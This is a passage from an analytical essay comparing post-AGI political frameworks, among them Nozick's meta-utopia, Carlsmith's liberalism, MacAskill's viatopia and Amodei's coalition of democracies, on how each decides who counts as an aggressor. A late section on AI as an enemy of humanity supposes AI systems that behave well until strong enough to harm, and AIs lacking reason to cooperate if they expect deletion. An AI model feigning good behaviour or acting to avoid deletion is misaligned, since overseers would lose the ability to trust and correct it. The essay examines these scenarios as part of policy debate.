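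The same test admits peaceful AI systems whose values are very strange. Carlsmith thinks that if humanity chose who should have a say over its long-term future, it should probably include such AIs, at least if they matter morally and already live among us. Excluding them merely for not being human would be prejudice, and excluding them for having different values would be an argument for excluding many humans too. Yudkowsky has worried about a parasitic wasp that someone makes intelligent but that still wants to lay its eggs inside everyone. Carlsmith replies that liberals do object to this kind of difference.

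He does not say which institution would apply the test. He writes that liberalism will "need hard power to defend itself" and that drawing the lines will take work. He also says that he is not presenting liberalism as a fully "neutral arbiter", and that drawing the lines probably requires specifically human values. He does not think keeping the peace is enough, either. In a footnote, he describes a world in which all conscious beings lose their property and die out through legal competition. To avoid that, he says, people who care about joy and beauty need to hold enough power to preserve those things.

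### When a culture spreads too well

In *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, a self-published article that adapts Nozick's framework to a world with AGI, Max Ramsahoye (2026) worries about something close to conquest by lawful growth. He classifies such worlds by how well communities preserve their own culture and how easily people and ideas cross between them. A meta-utopia needs a good deal of both. If cultures are strong but their borders are shut, some people will be trapped in terrible places. If borders are open but cultures are weak, a single culture may take over everywhere. If cultures are weak and borders are shut, civilisation stagnates.

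Ramsahoye describes three ways one culture could take over. A state with a decisive lead in AI might conquer the rest and then impose its beliefs, through propaganda designed for each person's psychological weaknesses or even through devices connected to the brain. A set of ideas might spread like a virus, without anyone intending it to displace the others. Or everybody might adopt the same vision of a good society, which he would regret even if the vision were good, because so many other possibilities would be lost. The first is aggression by almost any definition, but the other two need not involve an aggressor.

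He therefore asks for mechanisms to contain cultures with "strong, universalist, or expansionist tendencies". An expansionist culture aims to bring others under its way of life, and a universalist one believes its way of life is right for everyone. Nozick's missionaries are universalists in this sense, as are many Christians, Muslims and human rights campaigners. Ramsahoye thinks expansionists might accept a territory of their own to avoid a war they could lose. But he warns that they could be pretending, and that a group that wants to take over the world remains a potential threat unless security is perfect. So a community could follow every rule and still be suspected because of its aims.

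He argues that containment works only if cultural defences, which he calls shields, are stronger than cultural weapons, which he calls spears. A shield might be an AI system that filters hostile propaganda. He concludes that if the spears are stronger, other communities can no longer contain an expansionist culture and must resort to its exclusion from the cooperative system "(or even elimination)". He does not explain what elimination would involve, and it could mean closing a movement's schools or something much worse.

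This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his plan. Ramsahoye wants the move to meta-utopia to rest on voluntary cooperation, and he warns against central imposition. He proposes only non-violent, targeted interventions to dismantle an illiberal regime that traps its own members, yet he contemplates harsher treatment for a culture that wins too many converts. He could reply that a message built to bypass a person's judgement is a weapon, which is a reasonable view of some of the techniques he describes. But he gives no test for distinguishing such a message from a very persuasive sermon.

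Shields also have a drawback, Aaron Aggarwal argues in a section he wrote for the same article. A community that closes its borders and filters its news to keep out a foreign culture also keeps its own members in and silences its dissenters. Aggarwal thinks a middle way exists only if defence can be selective, and he regards whether it can be as an open empirical question.

A democratic world federation would make the decisions, advised by a parliament of AI representatives, each speaking for one culture. Ramsahoye hopes that this parliament would allow "non-biased" decisions for a whole civilisation, but he does not claim to be neutral about the cultures themselves. He wants to avoid both a single culture that shuts out valuable ones and an unlimited variety that includes "morally disvaluable" ones. Under his plan, cultures would be free from interference only if they met minimum liberal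 standards, above all the freedom to enter and leave.

### A structure that others cannot easily overturn

Ramsahoye places meta-utopia after a stage he takes from the Scottish philosopher William MacAskill, who calls it viatopia. In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, published in January 2026, MacAskill defines viatopia as a state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that future turns out to be. In a note, he specifies that its expected value must be at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, which he sets at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today.

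MacAskill compares humanity to lost travellers who do not know their destination but know they should get to higher ground. He lists things that would help a society whatever its people's aims, including wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. He models these on Rawls's "primary goods", which any rational person wants whatever else he wants. The society should also keep many futures possible and help better arguments win over time. The last item is enough stability that these structures "cannot be easily overturned".

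That condition implies that someone might try to overturn them, but MacAskill does not say who, or whether it would matter if they used votes or weapons. He calls his list provisional and leaves a concrete picture of viatopia to later essays in the series. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he had already described the underlying difficulty as the lock-in paradox, in which a society may have to fix some ideas and institutions to prevent a more complete fixing of its values. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* also raises the questions of what would stop the temporary arrangement in such plans from becoming permanent, and who would decide that people had reflected for long enough.

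The Forethought essay mentions liberal neutrality once, in a note, where MacAskill associates it with "protopianism" rather than viatopia. Protopianism is the view that people should solve urgent problems one at a time without any larger vision, which he finds insufficient for the arrival of superintelligence. Viatopia, by contrast, aims at whatever would make the future go best, though he wants people with many different moral views to be able to share that aim. In another note he says one could read Nozick's meta-utopia as a proposal for viatopia, and that Alexander's Archipelago is similar. A viatopia built on either model would adopt its rules about force and exit, but he does not commit himself to them.

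### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, starts from a conflict between existing states. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he proposes that a coalition of democracies gain a lead in powerful AI by securing its supply chain and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and would share the benefits of AI with countries that support its strategy of promoting democracy. As more countries accept this offer, Amodei expects the worst adversaries to become isolated and eventually be better off giving up the competition than fighting a stronger opponent.

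In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei names the Chinese Communist Party as the government he worries about most. He says he has no animus against China and is worried because it combines strength in AI with autocracy and a surveillance state. This resembles Schmitt's view that an enemy need not be evil. Unlike Schmitt, Amodei also lists dangers on his own side, including democratic governments and AI companies, though he admits it is awkward for the head of an AI company to say so. He wants democracies to use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic rivals.

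Amodei draws the line by both a regime's form of government and its strength in AI. The coalition's members would decide which countries to deny chips, and they would not wait for an attack. An autocracy that has invaded nobody could therefore complain that he treats it as a rival because of what it is. He would agree, but would say that a world in which autocracies led in AI would be far more dangerous.

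### The plans compared

| Plan | Whom it excludes | By what test | Who decides | What they face | Claim to neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick's meta-utopia | Imperialistic utopians who act on their creed | Force against others, or a planned step towards it | A central authority whose form he leaves open | The authority stops them, but they may live by their creed with willing members | Yes: the rules have a justification that does not depend on whom they benefit |
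| Alexander's Archipelago | Communities that invade, pollute, send unwanted media or trap their members | A breach of UniGov's rules | UniGov | Military force, up to the destruction of a city | Yes: a neutral principle, a neutral capital and impartial lessons |
| Carlsmith's liberalism | Killers, torturers and slave-owners, human or AI | Violating the boundaries of others, including victims at home | He does not say | Defensive force; groups that only want other things face competition | No: it takes a stand |
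| Ramsahoye's meta-utopia | Expansionist and universalist cultures; communities that trap their members | The culture's aims and its power to spread; freedom to enter and leave | A world federation with a parliament of AI representatives | Containment, then exclusion "or even elimination"; non-violent intervention against those that trap members | For the AI parliament, but not for the choice of cultures |
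| MacAskill's viatopia | He does not say, but presumably anyone who would overturn its structures | None stated | He does not say | He does not say | No, though he wants people with many moral views to share the aim |
| Amodei's coalition | Autocracies that compete in AI, above all China | Form of government and strength in AI | The member governments | Loss of access to chips, isolation and a stronger opponent, with shared benefits if they stop competing | No: it names its rivals |

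## Whether these plans impartially exclude only aggressors

A pluralist framework is easiest to defend if it impartially excludes only aggressors. Peaceful communities then have nothing to fear from it, whatever they believe, and aggressors are responsible for their own exclusion. Nozick comes close to claiming that his meta-utopia meets this standard, while Amodei makes no such claim for his plan. The claim can fail because people disagree about what aggression is, because a plan also excludes groups that have attacked nobody, or because the judge is partial.

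### Aggression without agreed boundaries

People can agree that a territory has been invaded only if they agree whose it is. The UN could list acts of aggression in 1974 because states had settled most of the world's borders, and the list is least useful where borders were still disputed. India and Pakistan both claim Kashmir, so each can describe the other's soldiers there as invaders.

AGI may open up far more territory that nobody owns. Carlsmith cites an estimate that about twenty billion galaxies are within reach, and he denies that the distant ones are "ours" in any meaningful sense. Existing law barely addresses who may claim such territory. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, no state may claim sovereignty over the Moon or any other celestial body, by occupation or otherwise. The treaty does not clearly settle whether a company may keep what it mines there, and since 2015 the United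 States has let its citizens do so.

Suppose one community sends self-copying machines to take apart asteroids that another community planned to use, and the second community shoots the machines down. Under the treaty, owners keep their rights to objects they launch into space, so the second community has destroyed property, while the first has only taken rock that no one owned. A ban on aggression would therefore protect whoever arrived first, probably the community with the best AI.

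Nozick raises this difficulty in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* when he asks whether an astronaut who clears a patch of Mars comes to own the patch, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe. He adapts a condition from John Locke and requires that taking something unowned not leave others worse off than if it had stayed unowned. This would stop someone from seizing the only water hole in a desert and charging what he liked. It would restrain the asteroid miners much less, because they could take nearly everything and still leave the others slightly richer through trade.

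The communities could divide unclaimed resources equally instead. A community could then gain by splitting into ten if the shares are per community, or by multiplying if they are per head, which digital minds that can copy themselves might do overnight. Any of these rules is defensible, but people have to choose one before anybody can break it, and the choice affects who will later look like the aggressor. Agreeing is easier before the land has much value. In the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, twelve states agreed to leave rival claims as they stood, and nobody has since fought a war over the continent.

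Communities also disagree about whether persuasion can be an attack. The UN definition of aggression covers only armed force, but Ramsahoye expects that AI will be able to steer what a population values through small nudges that people experience as their own free choices. The victims would then have no complaint, and someone else would have to declare that their change of mind was not genuine.

American courts faced this problem in the 1970s, when parents sought legal control over adult children who had joined new religious movements, so that "deprogrammers" could try to make them give up their new beliefs. In *Katz v. Superior Court* (1977), a California appeals court set aside orders granting parents this control over several young members of the Unification Church. It reasoned that a judge who asks whether faith or coercive persuasion changed someone's mind is already questioning the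 faith.

A framework can avoid part of the problem by banning certain methods, whatever the message. It could forbid anyone to conceal that an AI is speaking, or to interfere with a device in someone's brain. The ban would have to cover the framework's own officials, including the teachers whom Alexander's UniGov sends to every community's children. The ban would not stop an AI preacher that admits it is an AI and is simply very convincing. A framework that excludes only aggressors has to let that preacher speak to anyone willing to listen.

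### Groups that have attacked nobody

Alexander and Carlsmith would both act against people who have never bothered outsiders but who trap or torture members of their own community. It is fair to call them aggressors, since imprisoning someone is an attack even if the jailer never crosses a border. But whoever enforces the framework must then decide who can be a victim. If a community regards its digital servants as tools and the enforcers regard them as slaves, the community will see a rescue as an invasion.

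Ramsahoye departs further from the claim, because he wants to contain cultures with universalist tendencies even if they only preach. His own federation has such tendencies. Its members would hold that everyone everywhere should be free to leave their community, and would intervene to dismantle a regime that disagreed. Mouffe (2010), in *Agonistic Politics in a Multipolar World*, warns that people who treat Western democracy as the only legitimate kind are bound to present those who reject it as "enemies of civilization". She overstates this, since many liberals think a society is mistaken without calling it an enemy. But if universalism is a reason for containment, Ramsahoye cannot consistently exempt his own federation.

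Growing power is a better reason to act early. An essay on the blog No Set Gauge points out that a free society that permits all peaceful competition may bring about its own end, because some people may gain enough power to violate other people's boundaries. A framework that waits for them to attack may act too late.

The framework can act sooner without accusing anyone. Americans may elect the same president only twice, and the limit applies to honest presidents as well as would-be dictators. The framework could similarly cap how much computing power or military AI any one community may control, provided the cap also binds whoever enforces it. Carlsmith's law-abiding paperclip-makers would have a real grievance if they reached the cap, since they have wronged nobody, but they could still vote and keep their paperclips. Defenders could then truthfully say that the framework punishes only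 aggressors, but they would have to admit that it also restrains some innocent people.

### An armed community with a universal creed

The hardest cases are those in which a group with a universal doctrine is growing more powerful and has an innocent explanation for it. Suppose a religious community of three million people has its own territory inside a pluralist framework. Unlike the movement in the earlier example, it lets anyone leave. Its scripture foretells that the whole world will one day live under its law, without saying how. The community starts to build a missile shield and a large fleet of autonomous drones. Its leaders say these are for defence against a neighbour, which has also been arming and gives the same explanation.

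Nozick's central authority would have to ignore the prophecy, since a belief that one creed will triumph harms nobody. It could stop the community from arming if the drones were a planned step towards an attack, but it would first have to find out what the leaders intend. Elsewhere in the book, Nozick thinks people may forbid an activity merely because it is risky, such as driving with epilepsy, if they compensate the person for the disadvantage. The authority might therefore disarm the community and guarantee its defence in exchange. The community would then have no army to fall back on if the authority turned against it.

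Alexander's UniGov would wait for an invasion. That rule is clear, but drones under AI control might win the war before UniGov's army arrived.

Carlsmith's standard also favours waiting, since the community has crossed nobody's boundary. International lawyers often judge claims of self-defence by a formula that the American secretary of state Daniel Webster used after British forces destroyed the steamer *Caroline* in American waters in 1837. It requires the need for self-defence to be overwhelming, leaving "no moment for deliberation". A neighbour could meet that test if he saw the drones taking off towards his cities, but not if he had only read the scripture.

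Ramsahoye would probably have contained the community for its prophecy before it built anything. Since he suspects that expansionists may be pretending, the leaders could not clear themselves by promising to stay at home, or even by years of good behaviour. This is a serious fault, because Rawls asked for reasons to believe that the intolerant are dangerous, and a group's record can supply such reasons only if a good record would count in its favour.

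Amodei's answer would depend on the community's government. If it were an autocracy with strong AI, his coalition would try to deny it chips before it built any drones. If it were a democracy in the coalition, the other members might welcome the same drones as a contribution to the common defence. MacAskill's sketch of viatopia is too general to give an answer.

Inspectors can easily count drones and check whether members may leave or whether a drone has crossed the border. But someone has to judge what the leaders intend, whether the neighbour's build-up justifies theirs, and what either side would do with a lead. A framework can reduce the need for such judgements by limiting every community to the same number of drones. Nobody then has to interpret the scripture, and exceeding the limit is a breach whoever does it. This works less well for AI, because the same data centre can be used to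 design vaccines or plan an invasion.

Asking whether the weapons are defensive seldom helps. At the 1932 disarmament conference in Geneva, delegates tried to agree on which weapons were offensive. Britain and the United States classed submarines as offensive, while countries with weaker navies called them defensive. Even defences can be a threat, because they can let a government attack without fearing retaliation. This worried the United States and the Soviet Union enough that they agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences.

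Some technologists reply that AI could make defences so strong that nobody would need to guess at anyone's intentions. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that states are safest when defence has the advantage over attack and they can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. *No Set Gauge* gives encryption as the best existing example of strong defence, since it takes almost no time to apply and could take a supercomputer hundreds of years to break. The essay also notes that in the physical world it is harder to defend than to destroy. Communities may therefore be able to protect their secrets long before they can protect their cities, and their neighbours would still fear the drones.

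### Who judges, and who commands the enforcers

The political theorist David Held proposed that democratic states should begin to make and defend a law for all the world's citizens. Mouffe (2005), in *On the Political*, asks who would decide which states are democratic, and has no doubt that whoever decides would use the Western definition. She quotes Schmitt's remark that "Caesar is also lord over grammar", meaning that whoever has real power can determine what words such as "peace" and "intervention" mean. The same question applies to Amodei's coalition. A world federation would include more of the people it judges, but its members might still disagree about what "aggressor" means.

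The federation would also be worth capturing. *No Set Gauge* observes that people need some central power to enforce their rights, and that this power becomes "the target of every seeker of power and rent". Someone who wanted to rule the other communities would do better to take over the framework's enforcement than to fight it.

A framework can make this harder by requiring several reviewers to approve an exclusion. Suppose there are five, and each would approve excluding a peaceful community one time in five and a real aggressor nine times in ten. If all five must agree, they will exclude a peaceful community in about one case in 3,000, but will fail to exclude an aggressor in about four cases in ten. If three votes are enough, they will fail to exclude fewer than one aggressor in a hundred, but will exclude a peaceful community in about one case in seventeen. The framework might therefore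 let a majority impose reversible measures, such as an embargo on drone parts, and require unanimity for irreversible ones.

These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the reviewers make their mistakes independently. Five reviewers who all consult the same AI model would tend to make the same mistakes, so they would be little better than one reviewer.

Reviewers also need the power to stop the enforcer. Early in 2003, UN inspectors told the Security Council that they had found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons in Iraq and needed months more to finish. The United States and its allies invaded anyway, and American search teams later found no stockpiles either. The inspectors could not prevent the war, though their reports made it much easier for other governments to reject the case for it.

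AI could make the judging easier to test for bias, because anyone with access to an AI judge can have it decide the same case a thousand times with only the names changed. Nobody can do this with a human court. If the AI allowed an ally's drone fleet and condemned a rival's identical one, the communities could discover its bias before they agreed to obey it. They would still have to decide which differences may affect a verdict, and Amodei would say that a country's form of government should.

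Someone could also alter the AI judge after the test. *No Set Gauge* mentions cryptographic methods that let parties check each other's compliance with a treaty without handing their secrets to an authority. If engineers could extend these methods to the software the enforcers run, communities could check for changes to the judge without having to trust an authority.

### A line that nobody can move

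Many democracies are protected from a sovereign of Schmitt's kind partly by soldiers who would refuse his orders, but an army of machines might obey any order. *No Set Gauge* draws on an argument by MacInnes and colleagues, in *Anarchy as Architect*, that military technology has often affected how much power ordinary people had. Bronze weapons needed a rare metal and helped small elites to rule, whereas mass-produced firearms made rulers depend on large armies. A government whose soldiers and workers were machines would depend on its people much less, so its leader might be able to suspend all of the law in a country where nobody could before.

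Engineers could instead build machines that refuse unlawful orders. That would be a better safeguard than most constitutions have had, as long as nobody could secretly change how the machines determine what is lawful.

A lasting monopoly of force would also undermine Mouffe's view that any hegemony is temporary, since the people a hegemony excludes need some power to challenge it. In *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689), a founding text of liberal toleration, Locke refused toleration to atheists because he thought promises and oaths could not bind them. He also refused it to people whose religion put them in the service of a foreign ruler, and most readers think he meant Catholics.

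In 1828 the Irish Catholic Daniel O'Connell won a seat in Parliament that the law kept him from taking. Britain let Catholics sit the next year, largely because the government feared a rebellion in Ireland. Locke had justified his exclusions on security grounds, much as plans for a world after AGI justify theirs. Later generations could correct him partly because the people he excluded still had some leverage, whereas a government with a lasting monopoly of force could have ignored O'Connell.

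Some prohibitions should still be permanent. Few people want a future majority to be free to bring back slavery. But *No Set Gauge* points out that fixing rights permanently is also a kind of lock-in, and that technology can change what a right means. Letting everyone own a powerful computer seems harmless now, but it would not be if somebody could use one to create and torture a mind. A framework could make a few prohibitions permanent, such as those on conquest and slavery, and let every verdict against a particular group expire unless reviewers renew it. Germany's six-year cut to Die Heimat's public funding already works roughly this way.

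### AI systems as enemies of humanity

Schmitt's argument that humanity has no enemies would not apply to AI systems that set out to kill everyone, and people who fought them in humanity's name would be using the word "humanity" accurately.

But such a war would probably have people on both sides. A company might own some of the hostile systems, a state might depend on them, and some people might believe that AIs have rights. A government that claimed to fight for humanity could treat all these people as traitors to humanity, which is close to what Schmitt feared.

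The economist Robin Hanson accuses people who worry about AI risk of fearing AIs mainly because they are different. Carlsmith responds in another essay, *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* He reads Hanson as arguing that future AIs will be more like us than the worriers expect, and future humans less like us. Carlsmith finds the argument for the first claim weak, because an AI that learns to do human jobs may not have human values, and the law may not restrain AIs once they hold most of the power. He also thinks some fear of others is justified, and that if Bob likes murdering people and the rest of us do not, we may reasonably try to control him.

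A reader replying on the Effective Altruism Forum adds that AIs may never form a single side. Clever people could combine to defeat everyone else, but they don't, because being clever gives them no common cause. Schmitt holds that an enemy is a group, and AI systems may be no more of a group than clever people are. Another reader doubts that this would help much, since humans might end up in the same position even if the AIs were not united.

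Treating every AI as an enemy could create the enmity. Carlsmith argues that humans and AIs may for a time have roughly comparable power, and that AIs with different values might then choose to work with humans if they could expect a fair place in the outcome. An AI that expects to be deleted whatever it does has no such reason to cooperate. He also notes that humans are the ones creating these systems, and in most stories of AI risk they do it carelessly, which makes it harder to say who attacked whom.

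It is safer to judge AI systems by what they do than by what they are, but a dangerous AI might behave well until it was strong enough to do harm. Developers can test and retrain a suspect AI in ways that would be monstrous if a government used them on a religious minority. Whether retraining an AI that has harmed nobody would be an attack depends on whether the AI is the kind of being that can have boundaries, and there is little agreement on that.

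### Peter Thiel and the one-world state

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analytics company Palantir, opposes world governance of AI on religious grounds. In September 2025 he gave four private lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist, the deceiver who, in Christian tradition, will rule before the end of the world. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) reports from recordings that Thiel expects the Antichrist to win power by talking constantly about catastrophe and promising "peace and safety". He called Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist" because, he said, they argue for a world government that would stop science.

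Thiel repeated the lectures in Rome in March 2026 and has since co-written a second essay on the subject for the religious journal *First Things*. According to Lichtenberg's *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (2026), Thiel thinks worldwide treaties and coordinated pauses in AI development would give such a ruler the institutions he needs.

It is less clear how much of this comes from Schmitt. Thiel discussed Schmitt's work at length in his 2007 essay *The Straussian Moment*. The magazine UnHerd quotes him as saying that "Carl Schmitt struggled to identify a katechon in history" after 1948. The katechon is the New Testament's name for whatever holds back the Antichrist, and Schmitt used it in *The Nomos of the Earth* to explain the role of the medieval Christian empire. Thiel suggests that anti-communism played this part from 1949 to 1989. He also discussed Schmitt and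 the katechon in a 2024 interview on Conversations with Tyler.

The magazine Arc traces the core of Thiel's idea of the Antichrist to Schmitt, and e-flux's *The Algorithm and the Antichrist* makes a similar claim about Thiel's lectures. But WIRED's *The Real Stakes, and Real Story, of Peter Thiel's Antichrist Obsession* finds that Thiel's language often follows papers by the Austrian theologian Wolfgang Palaver, who was criticising Schmitt. Lichtenberg names the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov and Pope Benedict XVI as sources for the recent essay. So there is good evidence that Thiel borrowed from Schmitt's theology of history, but less evidence that he opposes AI treaties because of Schmitt's theory of the enemy.

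The two share a suspicion that anyone who promises to save mankind is asking for unlimited power. That suspicion is reasonable about a world state, but it applies to AI treaties only if they lead to one. States that agree to limit the training of AI models keep their armies and can usually withdraw. Thiel does not trust national power either, since he told his audience that the United States was the natural candidate for both the katechon and the Antichrist.

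Thiel also treats people who disagree about policy as servants of absolute evil, which Schmitt warned about. Lichtenberg objects that if regulators are legionnaires of the Antichrist, nobody can discuss an AI regulation with them in good faith, even if Thiel regards them as unwitting. Lichtenberg adds that light regulation would suit Thiel's investments. That is a reason for suspicion but does not refute him, and the label is the worse fault.

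### Armed blocs, regional poles and a partisan liberalism

Schmitt's argument leads to a world of several armed blocs. If nobody can judge impartially who the aggressors are, and a single enforcer would be too powerful, having several may be safer. People whom one bloc persecutes might find shelter in another, as French Protestants did in Prussia and the Netherlands after Louis XIV revoked their rights in 1685.

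But several blocs with AGI would repeat the problem of the armed community on a larger scale. Each would see the others' defences as preparations for attack, and their AI systems might leave them very little time to find out whether they were right. A small community would depend on the leading power of its own bloc, as in Schmitt's great spaces. His ban on outside powers would not settle how the blocs should divide the asteroids.

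Mouffe shares the fear of a single enforcer but draws a different conclusion. In *Agonistics*, she calls for a "pluralization of hegemonies", and in her 2010 essay she describes an order of large regional units in which several forms of democracy would count as legitimate. She accepts that international institutions are necessary but denies that they need a single power structure, because its centre would become the only seat of sovereignty. She expects conflict to continue in this regional order but to become a fight between enemies less often. Part of her evidence is that terrorism grew after the Cold War, when American dominance left few legitimate ways to challenge the world order, though she says this is not the only cause.

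Mouffe's theory of adversaries leaves unclear what would keep the regional poles in her proposal from being enemies, since they need not share the allegiance that unites adversaries inside a democracy. She also writes of "a plurality of just forms of society", which implies that some forms are unjust. This raises the question she put to Held, of who would decide which ones are. Santos finds a contradiction between her wish for many hegemonies and her aim of thinking "with Schmitt against Schmitt", and bases the criticism on how such blocs and alternative democracies have worked in practice.

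The poles could close some of the gap by agreeing on a few rules, such as a ban on conquest and a right to leave. Mouffe would then be defending something like a thin liberal framework, with the valuable added requirement that no pole be strong enough to make its own reading of the rules permanent.

A liberal who accepts these criticisms can still be partisan in a limited way. She openly opposes people who would rule others by force, but limits what she may do to them. In the case of the armed community, she would leave the prophecy alone and apply the same cap on drones to the community, its neighbour and the framework's own forces. If inspectors found too many drones, a majority of the reviewers could stop the supply of parts for a year, after hearing the community's reply. She would use force only against an attack that was under way or plainly about to begin. The community's leaders might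 still say that the arrangement serves somebody else's way of life, and they would be right that it is not neutral about conquest, but they would keep their territory and scripture and have a hearing in a year's time.
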